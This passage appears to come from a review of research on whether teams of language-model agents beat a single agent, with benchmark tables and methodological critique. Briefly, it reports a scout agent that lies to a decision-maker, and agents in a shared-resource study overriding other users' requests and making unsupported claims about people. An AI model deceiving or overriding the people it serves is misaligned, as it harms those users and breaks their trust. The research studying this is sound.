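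Two common kinds of team also fall outside the comparison:

- **Fresh samples.** When five agents solve a problem separately, their solutions are not summaries of one agent's reasoning. A majority vote can then cancel out some of their errors, though all five read the same question. An ideal reader could generate those five solutions itself, but only by spending the compute.
- **Separate searches.** If one agent reads court records and another reads newspapers, their messages contain facts that a single agent with a limited number of steps may never have seen. M is then no longer a function of C.

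Tran and Kiela allow for the first weakness, imperfect reading. If the single agent in effect reads a damaged version of C, the inequality no longer guarantees that it has more information than the team. They tested this on MuSiQue, using Qwen with 1,000 thinking tokens, by damaging the models' reasoning before the models wrote their answers. The table gives accuracy in percent at the mildest and heaviest levels of damage.

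| Damage to the reasoning | Single agent, mild | Sequential, mild | Single agent, heavy | Sequential, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words substituted (30%, 70%) | 24.3 | 21.7 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Words masked (30%, 70%) | 23.4 | 22.1 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| Words deleted (30%, 70%) | 24.5 | 22.1 | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| Irrelevant sentences added (10, 30) | 25.7 | 22.8 | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The team overtook the single agent only under heavy substitution and masking, and its larger lead was about 30 questions out of 1,175. The experiment tests long contexts only indirectly, because it damaged the models' own notes and not the material they had to read. The sequential team also had a second copy of its work, because it wrote intermediate results into its messages, which were not damaged.

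### Ten benchmarks with shared step limits

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with a single agent on a wider range of tasks. Its test framework, BenchAgent, gives every system the same model (GPT-4.1), tools and scoring. The single agent can take up to 15 steps. On tasks that need web research, it can also pass requests to a search helper, which can take up to 10 steps. The teams use the same kind of agent, each with the same limits.

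Five of the six teams have fixed designs: debate, CAMEL, AutoGen, ChatEval and Jarvis. In Jarvis, a controller plans a task and assigns the parts. The sixth team, EvoAgent, generates variations of its agents' prompts. Each system answered 3,302 questions in each of three runs.

| System | Accuracy | Difference from single agent | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.65% | – | 23,700 |
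| EvoAgent | 79.70% | +3.05 | 30,000 |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | −1.71 | 103,000 |
| Debate | 74.69% | −1.96 | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | −7.33 | 8,700 |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | −8.06 | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | −8.76 | 11,600 |

The systems had equal step limits but used different numbers of tokens. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used between a third and a half of the single agent's tokens, which may partly explain their low scores. The results for debate and ChatEval are stronger evidence against teams, since both scored lower than the single agent while using more tokens. ChatEval used over four times as many.

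EvoAgent was ahead of the single agent in all three runs, but it used 27% more tokens. Nearly two thirds of its advantage came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. It scored 94.6% there, compared with 78.3% for the single agent. On AIME, a maths competition, it did worse than the single agent, scoring 36.7% to 48.9%.

The single agent sometimes wasted tokens. On HotpotQA, it used about 78,000 tokens per question and scored 63.1%, while Jarvis used about 2,700 and scored 64.4%. All six teams also beat it on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. A better single agent might have used fewer tokens on these tasks, so the table doesn't show how the teams compare with the best that one agent can do.

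Fu and colleagues also ran each system once on GAIA, 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. With GPT-4.1, Jarvis solved 77 and the single agent 62, and Jarvis used fewer tokens. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, the single agent solved 51 and Jarvis 43, and every other team did worse than Jarvis. With only one run each, some of these differences may be due to chance, but Jarvis's advantage evidently did not carry over to Qwen3-32B. In a separate case study, a team that a lead agent formed during the task solved 110 with GPT-4.1, though with different software and limits.

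Small open models show a similar pattern. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) compared a single agent with four team designs, using five models with up to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks. The single agent scored highest in 13 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. If all five systems were equally good, it would come first in about six. It also made fewer calls, because every system had two rounds and a team makes more calls per round. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) held compute budgets constant across 260 configurations and found that the outcome depends heavily on the task.

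### Small models with tools

A team of small models might still compete with one large model. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a team from Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. An orchestrator plans the work and delegates to a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader, which don't communicate with each other. At every step, the orchestrator reads a short record of the team's work, whereas a single agent with direct access to the tools rereads its whole history.

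The table gives accuracy in percent. The single agents and the orchestrator could all reason at length before acting.

| Benchmark | 8B single agent | 8B team | 32B single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| MuSiQue | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The small team roughly matched a model four times its size and was clearly ahead only on AIME, by 6 problems out of 60. It beat a single agent using the same 8B model on all five benchmarks, with about 43% fewer tokens. This last comparison favours teams more than any other with known token use.

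The gains on AIME and GPQA did not come from delegation, though. When the orchestrator could reason at length, it made no tool calls on AIME and only five on the 198 GPQA questions, so it worked almost alone. Removing the short record lowered its AIME score from 55.0% to 36.7%, the same score the model gets without tools or helpers. On GPQA, the score fell from 58.6% to 50.5%, against 50.0% for the model alone. A single agent could also keep such a record, but Żywot and colleagues did not test that.

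On GAIA and MuSiQue, where the orchestrator did rely on its helpers, the team beat the 8B single agent by two questions on each benchmark. Delegation there saved tokens and time but did not clearly improve the answers. On GAIA, the team scored 23.0% with helpers of either 1.7 billion or 8 billion parameters.

### Coordinated and independent bug hunters

Searching a large body of software for security flaws is better suited to many agents, because no single context can hold all the code. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of using its model Claude Mythos Preview for this. In one, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. In the other, 45 agents with identical instructions chose where to look in 15 open-source projects, discussed their work on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided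 which findings were valid and new.

The coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But Anthropic had confined the independent agents to core directories, and roughly half of the coordinated group's findings lay outside them. Counting only findings in those directories, Anthropic judged that the two groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so much of the coordinated group's apparent advantage came from being free to search elsewhere.

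Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the two methods were largely complementary. Those 12 were more than half of the 21 flaws the independent agents found but under 5% of the coordinated group's 266. The independent agents had a quarter of the tokens and a smaller area to search, so it is unclear how many of the group's other 254 flaws they would have found under equal conditions.

Both methods used many agents, so the experiment tests coordination and doesn't compare teams with a single agent that has a continuous history. It does show a use of teams that the data-processing argument doesn't cover, because each agent read different code. The coordinated agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this specialisation to beat uncoordinated search in future, but it had not yet made findings in the same directories noticeably cheaper.

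### What agents lose when they must share information

Two agents that each hold half of a problem have to communicate well just to match one agent that holds all of it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured the cost as

tax = (score of one agent with all the information) − (score of two copies with half each).

The researchers wrote 32 puzzles that a single agent can usually solve, such as finding a path through a grid or assigning items under constraints. They split each puzzle between two agents so that neither half was enough to determine the answer. The two agents could exchange up to 50 messages, while the single agent answered once and could revise once. The pair often had more chances to work through a puzzle, so a lack of compute probably didn't cause the tax.

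All 11 models scored lower in a team than alone. The weakest lost roughly half of their solo score, and stronger models lost less. For every model, the loss was largest on spatial puzzles, where one wrong step spoils the rest of a path, and smallest on constraint puzzles.

Sun and colleagues used descriptions of 700 failures to identify four stages at which conversations break down. Suppose each agent has half of a road map and they need a route from one town to another.

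1. Grounding fails if one agent assumes a road that appears on neither half.
2. Querying fails if it doesn't ask its partner about the roads it can't see.
3. Integration fails if the agents propose a route without first combining their two lists of roads.
4. Re-derivation fails if the partner accepts the route without tracing it on its own half.

Another model labelled the conversations for these four failures, and its labels mostly agreed with those of human experts. Integration was the best single predictor of the tax. Most failed conversations broke down at two or more stages, so it is hard to tell from the labels alone which failure caused the loss.

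Sun and colleagues therefore added one instruction per stage to the agents' prompt, then removed the instructions one at a time. The table shows how much of the tax each version recovered, with margins of error of about 13 to 15 points.

| Instructions in the prompt | Share of the tax recovered |
|---|---|
| All four | 38.3% |
| All except grounding | 27.7% |
| All except querying | 18.4% |
| All except integration | 36.3% |
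| All except re-derivation | 9.9% |

Changing the prompt recovered more than a third of the loss, so part of the problem was how the agents talked rather than their ability to solve the puzzle. Telling the agents to recompute the answer seems to have helped most. Telling them to combine their information made little difference, even though failure to combine it had been the best predictor. This may be because agents have to combine their maps anyway to check a route properly.

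Replacing one of two strong models with a weak one lowered the score, but it stayed above the midpoint between the strong and weak pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.932 out of 1 and two copies of the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano averaged 0.352, which puts the midpoint at 0.642. Mixed pairs scored 0.756 or 0.706, depending on which model took which half.

These puzzles split the information between two agents, so the tax doesn't apply directly to a debate in which every agent sees the full question, or to a task small enough to give to one agent. It is most relevant where agents must work from different files, searches or private records.

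Teams also lose correct answers when nothing has been withheld. In one BenchAgent run, Fu and colleagues compared the first answer of ChatEval's maths expert with the team's final output on 371 grade-school problems. The team turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6. In at least one case, the agents' replies still contained a correct answer that the final output left out. Keeping the expert's answer unless another agent identified a specific error might have saved some of the 36.

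Cemri and colleagues (2025) catalogued such breakdowns in MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in multi-agent systems. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, the failures often stem from poor communication, agents working at cross purposes and insufficient checking. The puzzle experiment supports insufficient checking as a cause, because the instruction to recompute the answer helped most. A taxonomy of team failures doesn't show whether a single agent would have succeeded on the same task.

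#### Facts that only one agent knows

Anthropic tested a harder version of the information problem, known in research on human groups as a hidden profile. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. They all know the same three points in favour of the first candidate, and each also knows one point in favour of the second that the others don't. Each agent alone sees three points for the first candidate and one for the second, but together they know four points for the second. To choose well, the agents have to share their private facts and take each other's seriously.

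Groups of four agents running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running the other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%, worse than chance, because the facts they shared favored the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. As in the puzzles, the gap between the group and the single agent was smaller for stronger models.

Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter would help them on hidden profiles but make them easier to mislead. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Older models in particular kept trusting the liar even when its reports contradicted the others.

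#### More agents, more overlap

Adding agents can also waste compute through duplication. When Anthropic started 30 copies of one model on a shared software project, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name. In a longer test, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based game. As the groups grew, the share of proposed changes that were merged into the common code fell, and the drop was steep for the two oldest models. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still merged most of their changes. All the games were poor, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

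Larger teams also produce longer conversations, which models read less reliably. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of team size from that of conversation length by padding every conversation with neutral text to the same length. Their agents all ran on Qwen2.5-72B, spoke in turn for three rounds, and read everything said before. On abstract algebra, accuracy rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.6% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight.

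Since length was constant, Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the effort of coordinating. The evidence is weak because each score covers only 17 questions asked three times, and the drop from four agents to eight is four answers out of 51. Neutral padding is also easier to ignore than another agent's mistaken argument. The result suggests that long conversations are not the only reason large teams do worse, but the experiment is too small to show how much of the loss comes from coordination.

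## Why a fixed design does not transfer across tasks

Jarvis, one of the teams Fu and colleagues tested with GPT-4.1, beat a single agent on GAIA but scored lower than it across a set of ten benchmarks. The overall result also depends on how much each benchmark counts. The weakest design trailed the single agent by 8.8 points when all questions were pooled and by 11.3 when the benchmarks were weighted equally.

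*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* is the largest controlled test of how designs carry over from one task to another. Kim and colleagues ran a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, of which GPT-5 was the strongest. They tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. They kept the tools and task prompts the same, so only the model and the arrangement of agents changed.

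### Six benchmarks and four kinds of team

All six benchmarks are agentic. Finance Agent contains questions for an entry-level analyst, and BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers are scattered across several websites. PlanCraft tasks involve making a Minecraft item from a given stock of materials. WorkBench covers office tasks such as sending emails and booking meetings, SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from software projects, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks.

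The table shows success rates averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% | Independent, about 55% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | Independent, 17.0% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% | Independent, about 21% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% | Independent, about 56% |
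| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | Independent, 44.4% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% | Centralized, 27.8% |

The centralized team gained 28 points in finance and lost almost 29 in PlanCraft, where it scored 28.2%. Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average relative change was −0.3%, with a standard deviation of 37.5%, so large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Each of the four designs was the best team on at least one benchmark. Kim and colleagues also report that the designs ranked almost the same across domains, with a correlation of 0.89, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

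The last two rows are much less certain than the others. Each model attempted only 20 tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 20 on Terminal-Bench, so each design's average over nine models covers 180 attempts per benchmark. The hybrid team succeeded on two fewer attempts than the single agent on SWE-bench, and the independent team succeeded on one more on Terminal-Bench. For one model and one design, the 95% interval typically extends 20 points either way. The finance and PlanCraft results come from 50 and 100 tasks per model, and the differences there are large enough that they are very unlikely to be luck.

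### A stone wall and a merger

Kim and colleagues examined records of individual runs to see why the results for finance and PlanCraft went in opposite directions. One PlanCraft task is to make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone. In three turns, a single agent looks up the recipe, which calls for six blocks in a two-by-three pattern, moves the blocks to the crafting grid, and makes the wall.

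The centralized team split the crafting task among three agents. One researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, and the third did the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory, but the team spent part of its budget on messages about them.

In the finance example, a single agent answering a question about a merger searches the news and finds only superficial results, then searches company filings in little depth, and spends turns 3 to 7 following further leads one after another. In the team, one agent reads regulatory news, another reads the filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. Each can start without the others' findings, and the orchestrator combines their three reports.

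The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because Finance Agent and PlanCraft also differ in how much the agent has to read and in how often a single agent succeeds. A direct test would compare two versions of the same task, one divisible and the other not.

The teams may also have done more work than the single agents. Kim and colleagues set out to give both equal budgets, but they report that a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a centralized team's three workers could take up to 45 in total (three each in each of five rounds). Teams whose members communicated averaged 26 to 44 turns, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. The single agent also had about three times as many successes per token as the centralized team, although their overall success rates were almost the same (46.6% and 46.3%), so the two cannot have used the same number of tokens.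 Part of the teams' gain in finance may therefore come from searching more. Their loss in PlanCraft is stronger evidence against them, because they did worse there despite the extra turns.

### What might predict the result

Kim and colleagues propose several things a designer could check before choosing a team: whether the task divides into parts, how strictly its steps must be done in order, how many tools it involves, how well a single agent already does it, and whether the workers' results are checked before they are combined.

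#### Divisible and sequential work

Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1 to capture the structure of its task, and they estimate that teams stop being worthwhile above about 0.40. But the score barely separates Finance Agent (0.407), where teams gained the most, from PlanCraft (0.419), where they lost the most, and both are above the threshold. Kim and colleagues recognise this and conclude that the strict order of steps matters more than complexity in general.

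The score is also partly circular. One of its three ingredients is how much teams lose on the benchmark, and the researchers calibrated the final figure against the results. A designer facing a new task would have to run the teams before calculating the score meant to help decide whether to run them. The traces are more useful here because they suggest a question a designer can ask about almost any task beforehand, which is whether three people could start on it at the same time without waiting for each other.

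#### The number of tools

The benchmarks range from 2 tools (Terminal-Bench) to 16 (WorkBench). Kim and colleagues argue that having many tools puts teams at a disadvantage, because the agents split the budget and each has too little left to handle complicated sequences of tool calls.

The paper's evidence is a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 configurations. One term multiplies a design's efficiency (its success rate relative to the turns it used) by the number of tools. The paper interprets this term's coefficient, −0.096, as a penalty on inefficient teams. But single agents have the highest efficiency of the five designs, so taken at face value, the negative coefficient lowers the prediction most for single agents as tools are added, which favours teams.

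The success rates show the same pattern. The decentralized team beat the single agent by 3.5 points on WorkBench, which has 16 tools, and the worst losses were on PlanCraft, which has four tools. Kim and colleagues recommend a decentralized team for a task like WorkBench.

The tools result also has a statistical problem. Every configuration on a given benchmark has the same number of tools, so the 260 results contain only six different tool counts. An ordinary test gives the tools term a p-value of 0.002, but a test that allows for this grouping gives a far from significant 0.205. The number of tools may matter, but these data can't establish in which direction.

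#### Success above 45%

The study's best-known rule is that adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The reasoning is that a strong single agent leaves less to improve, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

In the regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect turns negative when P is above 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. The figure looks more exact than it is. The 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone would allow a threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

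The second number, −0.236, means that the benefit of extra agents shrinks as P rises. It isn't significant after allowing for the grouping by benchmark (p = 0.105), or after correcting for testing 19 terms at once (p = 0.084). A separate term, for the single agent's success rate alone, remains significant under both adjustments. It mainly means that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team, though Kim and colleagues treat it as confirmation of the threshold. A term that combines success with a measure of how errors spread gives somewhat better support. It suggests that error-prone designs lose more where single agents do well, and it remains significant after allowing for the grouping (p = 0.030) but not after correcting for the number of terms tested.

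A low single-agent success rate also doesn't guarantee that a team will do better. Single agents scored between 31% and 35% on three benchmarks, and the best teams improved on that by 28.2 points on Finance Agent, 0.6 on Terminal-Bench and 2.9 on BrowseComp-Plus. Above the threshold, the best team scored 22 points lower than a single agent on PlanCraft and 3.5 points higher on WorkBench.

Kim and colleagues report that the 45% rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations (94%) of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Their detailed scores match this count if the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams. That comparison makes the rule look better than it is, because each score is based on 20 tasks and the best of four teams can easily beat a low single-agent score by luck. If the single agent is instead compared with the average of the four teams, the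 rule is right in 13 of the 16 cases. The three failures are all on Terminal-Bench, where the single agents did poorly and the teams did slightly worse on average.

In the journal version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The rule has some value because testing a single agent first takes little effort. If that agent already succeeds most of the time, a designer has less reason to build anything more elaborate.

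#### Checking before combining

In a centralized team, an orchestrator can catch a worker's mistake before it reaches the final answer. No agent could do this in the independent teams, which took no vote. The centralized team did better than the independent one on five of the six benchmarks. Its agents also failed less often to use information they had already established, at a rate of 8.3% compared with 24.1% in independent teams.

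In the study by Kim and colleagues, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in each run's records, how much extra work failures between agents caused, not how many more answers were wrong. The effect on results is small. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18, and Kim and colleagues put the general range at about 1.1 to 1.3.

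Adding channels for checking also leads to more coordination errors. Misread messages and clashes over who does what occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which combine both patterns.

### Choosing a design with the equation

The full regression has 20 parameters and a cross-validated R² of 0.373, which means its predictions account for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations that Kim and colleagues left out when fitting the equation.

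Most of this predictive power remains without the coordination measures. An equation containing only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents scores 0.360. The full equation scores 0.013 higher, much less than the standard deviation of its score across test splits (0.170). One likely reason for the small gain is that each coordination measure has only one value per design, so the measures do little more than label the five designs. For example, the equation uses the same efficiency value for centralized teams in finance, where they excelled, and in PlanCraft, where they failed.

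The equation did much better at choosing between designs. It picked the best one for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a method that used only the model's ability. If GPT-5's finance results are left out, for example, the fitting data still include other models' finance results and may include those of other GPT-5 teams. The 87% therefore applies to choosing a design for a benchmark that has already been studied, not for a new kind of task. When Kim and colleagues left out whole benchmarks, they found success rates difficult to predict, though they expect the ranking of designs to be more stable.

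They also tried the equation on three newer models, using BrowseComp-Plus, one of the benchmarks they had fitted it to. The table gives success rates in percent.

| | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for all three models | 52.1 | 41.3 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 35 | 48 | 48 | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 40 | 44 | 50 | 44 |
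| Gemini 3 Flash | 34 | 36 | 48 | 40 | 40 |

The equation makes the same predictions for all three models because they have the same score on the index of general ability. It ranks the hybrid team first and the single agent second. Its predictions for the centralized team were close, but the hybrid team was not the best choice for any of the three models, and the single agent came last with both Gemini models. The equation therefore isn't much help in choosing a design.

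These results also show that a design may not transfer between models, even on one benchmark. Compared with a single agent, a team of agents working independently scored ten points lower with GPT-5.2 and four points higher with Gemini 3 Pro. The best team size also depends on the model. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine, teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralized teams running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

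### How order limits a team's speed

A more general account of sequential work comes from computing. Engineers have long had to decide when to spread a program over many machines, and *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory they developed for this to agents. Like those machines, agents see only part of the situation, work at the same time, exchange messages and sometimes fail.

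The central formula is Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel and s agents share it, the job finishes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a job has 20 parts, each of which takes one agent a minute, and ten of them must be done in sequence. A single agent needs 20 minutes. With five agents, those ten parts still take ten minutes and the other ten take two, so the team needs 12 minutes and is 1.67 times as fast. Adding more agents cannot bring the time below ten minutes, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2.

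| Share that can run in parallel | Speed-up with five agents | Limit with any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.57 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.25 |

The law assumes that the ordered and parallel parts run at separate times, but a team may be able to overlap them. In the example, one agent could do the ten ordered parts while a second does the other ten. They would finish in ten minutes, while the law gives 15. The middle column can therefore be too low for a well-planned team, but the limits in the last column still hold.

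Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the prediction on programming jobs with 20 parts, such as writing a library of mathematical functions. They made three versions of each job, one for each row of the table, and gave them to teams of one to five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The versions involve the same kind of work and differ only in their dependencies, so this is close to the experiment missing for finance and PlanCraft.

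When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the teams gained most on the parallel jobs, less on the mixed ones and almost nothing on the serial ones, as the law predicts. On the serial jobs, teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent on average but were only 1.13 times as fast.

The results were worse when agents chose their own parts. The median team with assigned work was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while the median self-organizing team was only 0.88 times as fast. Its members edited the same file at the same time, replaced code a teammate had written, and started on parts whose prerequisites didn't exist yet. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. One advantage of self-organization was that agents could take over a slow teammate's remaining work, so the gap between the slowest agent and the average fell from 2.64 to 1.42 seconds.

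Amdahl's law explains why a team gains little on sequential work, but not why it can do worse than one agent, because the formula never gives a speed-up below 1. The losses must come from things the formula leaves out, such as messages and conflicting edits. The experiment measured speed, whereas Kim and colleagues measured success. Speed and success are connected when a team has a fixed budget, because steps used for coordination can't be used for the task.

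Other work on coding agents is consistent with this. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), a report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes two models that did worse together than one did alone. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle as peers without a hierarchy. Assigning the parts of a job in advance brings a team closer to the tool-like arrangement.

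### When unassigned agents do well

Agents without roles can still be the better choice on a different kind of task. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a shared directory of files, let them decide what to put in it, and compared these teams with the same number of agents working separately.

On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of communicating agents succeeded as often as a group of separate agents four times its size. Four communicating agents running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.922 on a shape-packing puzzle, while the best of four separate agents scored 0.893 and the previous record was 0.894. When the task was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits, a team of four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one of 1,957 bytes. The best program from four separate runs was 3,160 bytes,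 and the best human solution was 2,461 bytes.

The difference from the programming jobs probably comes from how much one agent's progress helps the others. Each part of a software library needs to be written only once, so a second agent working on the same part is at best redundant. In the packing puzzle, when one agent finds a better arrangement, the others can identify it by its score and start from it.

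Park and colleagues found that the advantage over separate agents depends on feedback that clearly measures progress and on having enough compute. Separate agents may do better when either is lacking. A designer who tests both arrangements on the right task but with too small a budget could therefore choose the wrong one.

### Decision rules and repairs

A fixed aggregation rule, like a fixed topology, does not transfer across tasks. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, whether voting or discussion did better depended on both the task and the model, so a simple policy such as voting on reasoning tasks and discussing factual knowledge would not have reliably picked the better method.

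Fixes for badly coordinated teams don't carry over reliably either. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but share a resource, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. They built four such environments with simulated users and tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four, the group got worse results when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

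The agents failed in different ways depending on the model and the environment, and the remedies differed too. Some teams stalled as they grew, while some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. When agents shared a budget, appointing a leader and stating the priorities clearly helped. For food orders, a simple block that kept an agent from ordering until it had read its messages helped. The block fixed more failed orders than rerunning them without it, so having a second attempt doesn't fully explain the improvement.

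These agents had different people to satisfy, so they had conflicts of interest that a team working on one shared task doesn't have. But the repairs are ordinary parts of team design. Having a leader is a choice of topology, and the block on ordering is a rule about when an agent may act. Neither repair would obviously have helped with the other problem, since a leader who hasn't read the messages can still place the wrong order.

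### The case for designing by hand

*The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if no design suits every task, a person can still design a good one for a particular kind of task. It suggests drawing ideas from research on human management. Its main example is a system for mathematical proofs.

They observed that a simple system tends to get stuck in one line of reasoning, which they call an idea basin. To avoid this, their prover first explores alternative approaches, and a team of agents then checks each promising answer. All the systems below ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and attempted 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a mathematics benchmark.

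| Organization | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 8 | 35% |
| Team of four | 13 | 57% |
| Phased prover | 18 | 78% |

The phased prover solved five more problems than the team of four, a difference too small to measure the improvement precisely, but the total gain of ten problems is large for a set of 23. Each part of the design addresses a difficulty of hard proofs. Most of the many possible approaches lead nowhere, and a wrong proof can look convincing until someone checks it step by step. In PlanCraft, a recipe determines what to do next, so exploring alternatives would mostly waste turns.

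A second experiment by Lattimer and colleagues supports that reading. The same ten agents scored up to 13 points higher in the better of the team structures tested, and which structure was better depended on the task. The researchers connect this to contingency theory, a long-standing view in management research that the best way to organize a company depends on its circumstances. Their results are evidence for designing teams carefully for each task.

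Formal mathematics also suits much larger teams. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using general tools and a shared database. Such a proof breaks down into many smaller statements that a computer can check individually, so agents can work on different statements and rely on each other's finished results. Few tasks are as divisible and as easy to check, and the same 1,000 agents would have little to do in a three-turn crafting task.

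A person may not have to find the right structure for each task. Mollick, who teaches and studies management, writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that he once expected organizing agents to take the kind of careful construction that goes into building a company. He now thinks AI can learn to organize work, much as newer models learned to plan steps that people once had to write into their prompts. He bases this judgement on recent products, not a controlled comparison. It is compatible with what Lattimer and colleagues found, because better organization can bring the same gain whether a person chooses it or a model picks a new one for each task.

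## Designs chosen anew for each task

If no fixed team suits every task, a system could choose a new team each time. Kim and colleagues' equation does this in a limited way by picking one of five ready-made designs for a benchmark. DyLAN, a forerunner, chose its members by their contributions, but a person still decided how the members exchanged messages. Two newer approaches leave more of the design to software. In one, a trained program reads each question and outputs a team for it. In the other, a lead agent decides during the task whether to create helpers.

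### Weighing success against cost

A program that designs teams needs a way to score them. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *G-Designer*, define the best team G for a question Q as the one that minimizes

−u(G(Q)) + β₁‖G‖ + β₂|Ĝ(Q̂) − G(Q)|.

Here u measures how good the team's answer is, and ‖G‖ measures the compute and messages the team needs. The last term measures how much the output changes when an attacker tampers with the question or the agents. Several later designers keep only the first two terms and maximize success minus a weighted penalty for resource use.

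The best design depends on the penalty for token use, which a person has to set. Suppose a chain of three agents solves 80% of questions using 2,000 tokens per question, and a fully connected team of five solves 84% using 10,000. With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the chain scores 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78 and the larger team scores 0.84 − 0.10 = 0.74. With a penalty of 0.002, the larger team scores higher, at 0.82 to the chain's 0.796.

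Zhang and colleagues tested teams of four GPT-4 agents on two MMLU subjects to argue that a team's design should depend on the question. On high-school biology, a chain of agents did about as well as GPTSwarm, a more elaborate learned network, and used 500 tokens where GPTSwarm used 7,800. On college mathematics, GPTSwarm scored 8.75 points higher than the chain. GPTSwarm also optimizes its agents' prompts, so the way it connects the agents may not explain the whole gap.

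G-Designer starts with agents whose roles and tools a person has chosen and a simple arrangement such as manager, programmer, reviewer. It turns each agent's description into a vector and adds the question as an extra node linked to every agent. A small neural network assigns each possible link a probability, and the system samples the final topology from these probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report 84.5% on MMLU and 89.9% on HumanEval, between 0.2 and 4.1 points above earlier topologies, with up to 95% fewer tokens on HumanEval.

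### Building a team one agent at a time

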